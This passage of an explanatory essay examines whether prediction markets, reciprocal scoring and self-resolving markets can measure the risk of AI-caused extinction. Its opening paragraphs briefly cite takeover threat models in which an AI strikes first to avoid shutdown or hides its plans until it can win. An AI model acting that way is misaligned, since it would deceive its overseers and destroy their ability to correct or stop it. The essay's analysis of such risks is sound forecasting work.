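The same method doesn't do well on the prices we can check. A power law fitted to the contracts for 100 and a million deaths predicts 11% for a billion, but the price was 7%. The curve could bend again before extinction, in either direction. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave reasons for both, which Hadshar summarised with the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Some argued that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others argued that AI might attack first to prevent people from shutting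 it down, and might need to succeed only once.

A more basic objection is that a sudden takeover might come without smaller disasters first. An AI planning a takeover would have reason to avoid attention until it could win, so people might see only a few self-driving car crashes and some hacked bank accounts before extinction. The true curve would then be almost flat at the high end, because nearly every disaster that killed a million people would kill everyone.

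Prices can't show this flat stretch if traders count only the worlds in which they survive. Let s be the chance that AI kills at least a million people but leaves survivors, and x the chance of extinction. The true chance of passing the threshold is s + x, but by the survival-conditional formula, a trader pays only

p = s / (1 − x)

Suppose she puts the total chance at 25%. What she pays depends on how much of it is extinction:

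| A million deaths, with survivors | Extinction | Total chance | Price she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 25.0¢ |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 21.1¢ |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | 11.8¢ |
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 6.3¢ |
| 0% | 25% | 25% | 0¢ |

Subtracting the price from the total chance gives a shortfall of x(1 − p). In the third row, that is 0.15 × 0.882, or 13.2 percentage points, so the price is less than half the total chance she assigns. The shortfall is proportionally larger at higher thresholds, where extinction makes up more of the total. If she sees a 2% chance that AI kills a billion people and leaves survivors, and a 5% chance of extinction, she pays 2.1 cents for a share with a 7% chance of winning.

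It also means that two such traders will pay the same for all eight contracts if they expect the same disasters in worlds with survivors, even if one puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 50%. Extending the curve to extinction therefore assumes that its probability can be inferred from the probabilities of smaller disasters, which the sudden-takeover objection denies.

The contracts are better at measuring the risk of disasters that most people would survive, but their terms can still be hard to apply. One user asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen, and the contracts' creator had not decided. After a very large disaster, a payout in US dollars might also be worth little to a survivor in Australia, even if the Australian government still worked.

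### Moratoriums and other linked events

A pessimist could instead bet on something that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. If she wins, she will probably be alive to spend the money, so she may be willing to pay a price above the moratorium's probability.

Suppose a contract settles at the start of 2030 and she gives the moratorium a 20% chance. She puts the risk of extinction before then at 2% with a moratorium and 12% without one, which makes the overall risk 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%. Her survival-conditional price is

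0.20 × (1 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.10) = 21.8 cents

Her fear of extinction adds only 1.8 cents. If she put the risk at 10% with a moratorium and 60% without one, the overall risk would be 50% and she would pay up to 36 cents.

Other traders would push the price back towards 20 cents. Someone who also gives the moratorium a 20% chance, but doesn't worry about extinction, will sell to her at 25 cents. If pessimists who would pay 36 cents hold a tenth of the money and everyone else would pay 20, the price in the model of cautious betting is the wealth-weighted average, 21.6 cents. An observer can't tell that price from one set by traders who think AI is harmless and give the moratorium a 21.6% chance.

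The direction of the distortion is also unclear. Governments might pass a moratorium because AI had become visibly dangerous. If the risk is 15% with a moratorium and 8.75% without one, the overall risk is still 10%, but she should pay only 18.9 cents. Betting may also affect the outcome, since YES holders have a reason to campaign for the moratorium and NO holders have a reason to oppose it.

Only extinction before settlement can distort the price, which limits the distortion further. If a contract lasts a year and a trader sees a 2% yearly risk of extinction, she has a 0.98 chance of surviving to settlement. Even if the event removed the risk completely, she would pay at most its probability divided by 0.98, or 20.4 cents for a 20% chance. At a 5% yearly risk, she would pay at most 21.1 cents.

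The distortion can be larger when the event itself raises the risk of extinction. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within the year and would carry a 10% risk of extinction before settlement, while the overall risk is 2%. A YES share is then worth 9.2 cents instead of 10. But few events that people bet on carry so much immediate risk. For most contracts of a year or less, the distortion is a few per cent of the price, which is too small to matter much to someone reading the odds of a new AI law, or to reveal what traders think about extinction.

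### Asking experts in 2100

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* will be settled by a poll of people who know how things turned out. Its creator promises to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and other experts in 2100 what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. If they answer 30%, a YES share would presumably pay 30 cents.

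Both YES and NO holders of this contract can collect something if humanity survives. Its price was 38% in September 2025, well above the 14% on Manifold's main contract for 2100. We would expect this gap if the payment problem had been holding down the main contract's price. But the two contracts cover different events, and only 17 people had traded the higher-priced one.

The experts will also be a biased sample, because the poll can take place only in a world that survived. Suppose that in 2023 there was an even chance that advanced AI would be hard to control, with a 60% risk of extinction, or easy to control, with a 2% risk. The right estimate was then 31%. Humanity survives in 40% of the hard cases and 98% of the easy ones, so only 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98), or 29%, of the surviving worlds are hard ones. If the experts have discovered which case they were in, they will answer 60% in the hard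 worlds and 2% in the easy ones. A YES share then pays an average of 18.8 cents across the surviving worlds, instead of the 31 cents that would match the right estimate.

Careful experts could set aside what they had learned since 2023 and still answer 31%. One Manifold user predicted that hindsight bias would be enormous. Another replied that people had managed to estimate the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much of it. The first user added that if human-level AI reliably leads to disaster, the poll will take place only in worlds where nobody built it, so the experts would be judging a technology they had never seen.

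The wait until 2100 also discourages trade, as it does for the main contract.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Polling experts this month instead of in 2100 would avoid both the wait and the biased sample. But the organiser would need another way to reward good answers, since nobody would yet know the outcome.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) explains that even a small chance of someone checking an answer is usually enough to make honesty the best strategy. This doesn't help with forecasts of extinction, because people can check them only if extinction doesn't happen.

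Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two separate groups.
2. Each forecaster submits a probability.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each group.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

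The organiser can pay everyone as soon as all the forecasts have been submitted. If each forecaster expects the others to research the question carefully, her own best estimate should also be a good guess at theirs.

But forecasters could also earn the prize by agreeing on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all expect the same answer, nobody gains by switching. The 500 million answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that Anna always does the serious modelling and everyone expects such modelling to lead to the same number.

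A forecaster may also ignore something she knows if she thinks the other group doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to be a problem when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They also warn that friends on opposite teams could coordinate their answers. An organiser can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

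Known disagreement is a bigger problem for extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes b but expects the other group's median to be m. She cares about accuracy with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and chooses her report f to minimise

α(f − b)² + π(f − m)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (αb + πm) / (α + π)

If a forecaster puts extinction at 20%, expects a median of 1%, and cares about the prize four times as much as accuracy, she reports (20 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 4.8%. In the paper's model, there is no gap between her own estimate and the median she expects, because each forecaster has one unbiased clue and expects the others' average to match it. But someone who has followed the debate about AI knows that many people disagree with her.

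The main test used questions with checkable answers. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten figures for the end of the month, such as COVID cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for forecasts close to the outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

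| Group | Score on median forecasts | Score on full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower scores mean smaller errors. Reciprocal scoring beat the control group on both measures. On the median forecasts, it did about as well as paying participants for accuracy. When participants also had to say how uncertain they were, it did somewhat worse than paying for accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

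Lehmann points out that this differed slightly from the proposed method. The participants were predicting a panel of better forecasters, and probably assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. They might behave differently when predicting people no better informed than themselves. The superforecasters also had a prize for matching real outcomes, which can't be offered for forecasts of human extinction. In a second study, two experienced teams predicted each other's estimates of how COVID policies would affect deaths, and their medians were fairly similar. But nobody could observe the true effects, so the agreement doesn't show that either team was right.

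### How the tournament rewarded its extinction forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so a forecaster who put extinction at 30% could say so and still score well by predicting that others would say 1%. This removed much of the pressure to agree, but it did not directly reward forecasters for the accuracy of their own estimates.

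The organisers could still ask whether people who understood the other forecasters had different views about AI. Hadshar compares the median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The pattern was similar for extinction from any cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the best fifth put the probability at 0.4%, and those in the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their low estimates.

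That could be right, but another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most forecasters give low estimates, someone who shares that view will predict the median well without knowing anything special about AI, while someone whose own estimate is 30% may guess too high. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group of people who often discuss forecasts with one another, and were no better at predicting the experts. The best fifth of AI experts also contained only five people.

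Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for scoring forecasters on how well they predict their peers' forecasts as well as on ordinary accuracy. They think even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save a great many lives on average. But there is little evidence that people who predict their peers well are also good at forecasting extinction by 2100.

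### Markets that pay by the last report

A self-resolving market replaces the outcome with the opinion of a later trader. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose this procedure:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and give a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
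3. The last report becomes the reference, r.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee.
5. Everyone else gains or loses according to whether her report was closer to r than the one before it.

If the earlier report was q₀ and hers is q₁, her score is

r × ln(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose a trader raises the estimate from 5% to 10%, and each point of her score is worth $100. If the last trader says 12%, she earns $3.56. If the last trader says 5%, she loses $1.67. The organiser can also run this as an ordinary market in which a YES share pays r dollars and a NO share pays 1 − r dollars, where r is the last trader's estimate. For an extinction contract, both sides could collect within weeks.

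Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The last trader sees enough reports after any one lie that the lie hardly affects her answer, so every other trader's best guess at that answer is their own honest estimate. If everyone repeats the opening figure, nobody improves on it and the scored traders earn nothing. The proof assumes that traders are rational, start from the same prior beliefs and have independent evidence.

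Disagreement about extinction may come more from different starting assumptions than from different evidence. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises a concern about the last trader's power when people divide into two camps. She might ignore the other camp's reports and give her own side's view.

Suppose 70% of traders put extinction at 1%, 30% put it at 30%, and neither camp learns from the other. If the last trader answers honestly, the expected value of her report, r, is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% = 9.7%. Everyone before her does best to report 9.7%, even though nobody believes it. A sceptic who honestly moves the market from 9.7% to 1% expects to lose $13.73, and a pessimist who moves it to 30% expects to lose $12.04. If the last trader doesn't know she is last, she has the same reason to report what she expects others to say.

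This resembles buying a doom contract for resale, since the payment depends on later opinion instead of extinction. But a YES holder doesn't need to find a buyer, because the organiser guarantees to pay whatever the last trader reports.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market that draws its result at random. If the final price is 12%, a program has a 12% chance of settling the contract YES. Participants start with equal balances and can share evidence by chat. The paper argues that they would then trade as if the contract depended on the truth. It reasons from an ordinary market's data, and describes this reasoning as not fully formalised.

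Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test their design on people, and they call for such tests. Lehmann describes a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers settled the market at its final prices. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results.

Lehmann also describes mixed results from tests of simpler schemes that pay people according to each other's answers. In one repeated game, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth, and people on a flat fee were more honest. The game was easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort. In another experiment, people had to guess which of two boxes the researchers had chosen, and could do extra work to draw a marble from it first. Those who bet on other participants'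 answers did more of this work than people without a reward for accuracy, but less than people who bet on which box was correct. So paying people for matching answers can encourage research when that is the easiest way to match.

### Tying the answer to a nearer question

Choice-matching, another method in Lehmann's review, pairs a question that nobody can check with one that can be checked soon. A forecaster might choose a range for the risk of extinction and also predict an AI result due next year. Her reward depends partly on the accuracy of her prediction and partly on the average accuracy of people who chose the same range. If she expects people who share her view of the risk to make the best short-term predictions, she should choose her range honestly.

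This requires the two beliefs to be closely linked, and for AI they may not be. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on three questions about AI benchmark performance by 2030, although the experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. If worried and unworried people make equally good short-term predictions, a forecaster earns the same whichever range she chooses.

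### Asking for an honest answer

Metaculus rewards forecasters with scores, medals and a public record. On questions where extinction would distort the incentives, the site encourages them to give their true beliefs. This may help, since Lehmann finds that people answer more honestly when researchers tell them that honesty will earn them the most, even without explaining how. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. The figure was 47% among those told that honest answers paid best, and 44% among those deciding with real money. Metaculus makes no such promise of payment, so its request could have a weaker effect.

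As in the tournament, forecasters have little to gain by lying. Under a squared-error score, a forecaster who honestly puts extinction at 10% has an error of 0.01 if humanity survives, compared with zero if she had said 0%. If her honest forecast is 2%, her error is only 0.0004. But she has just as little reason to spend a week working out whether the risk is 1% or 3%.
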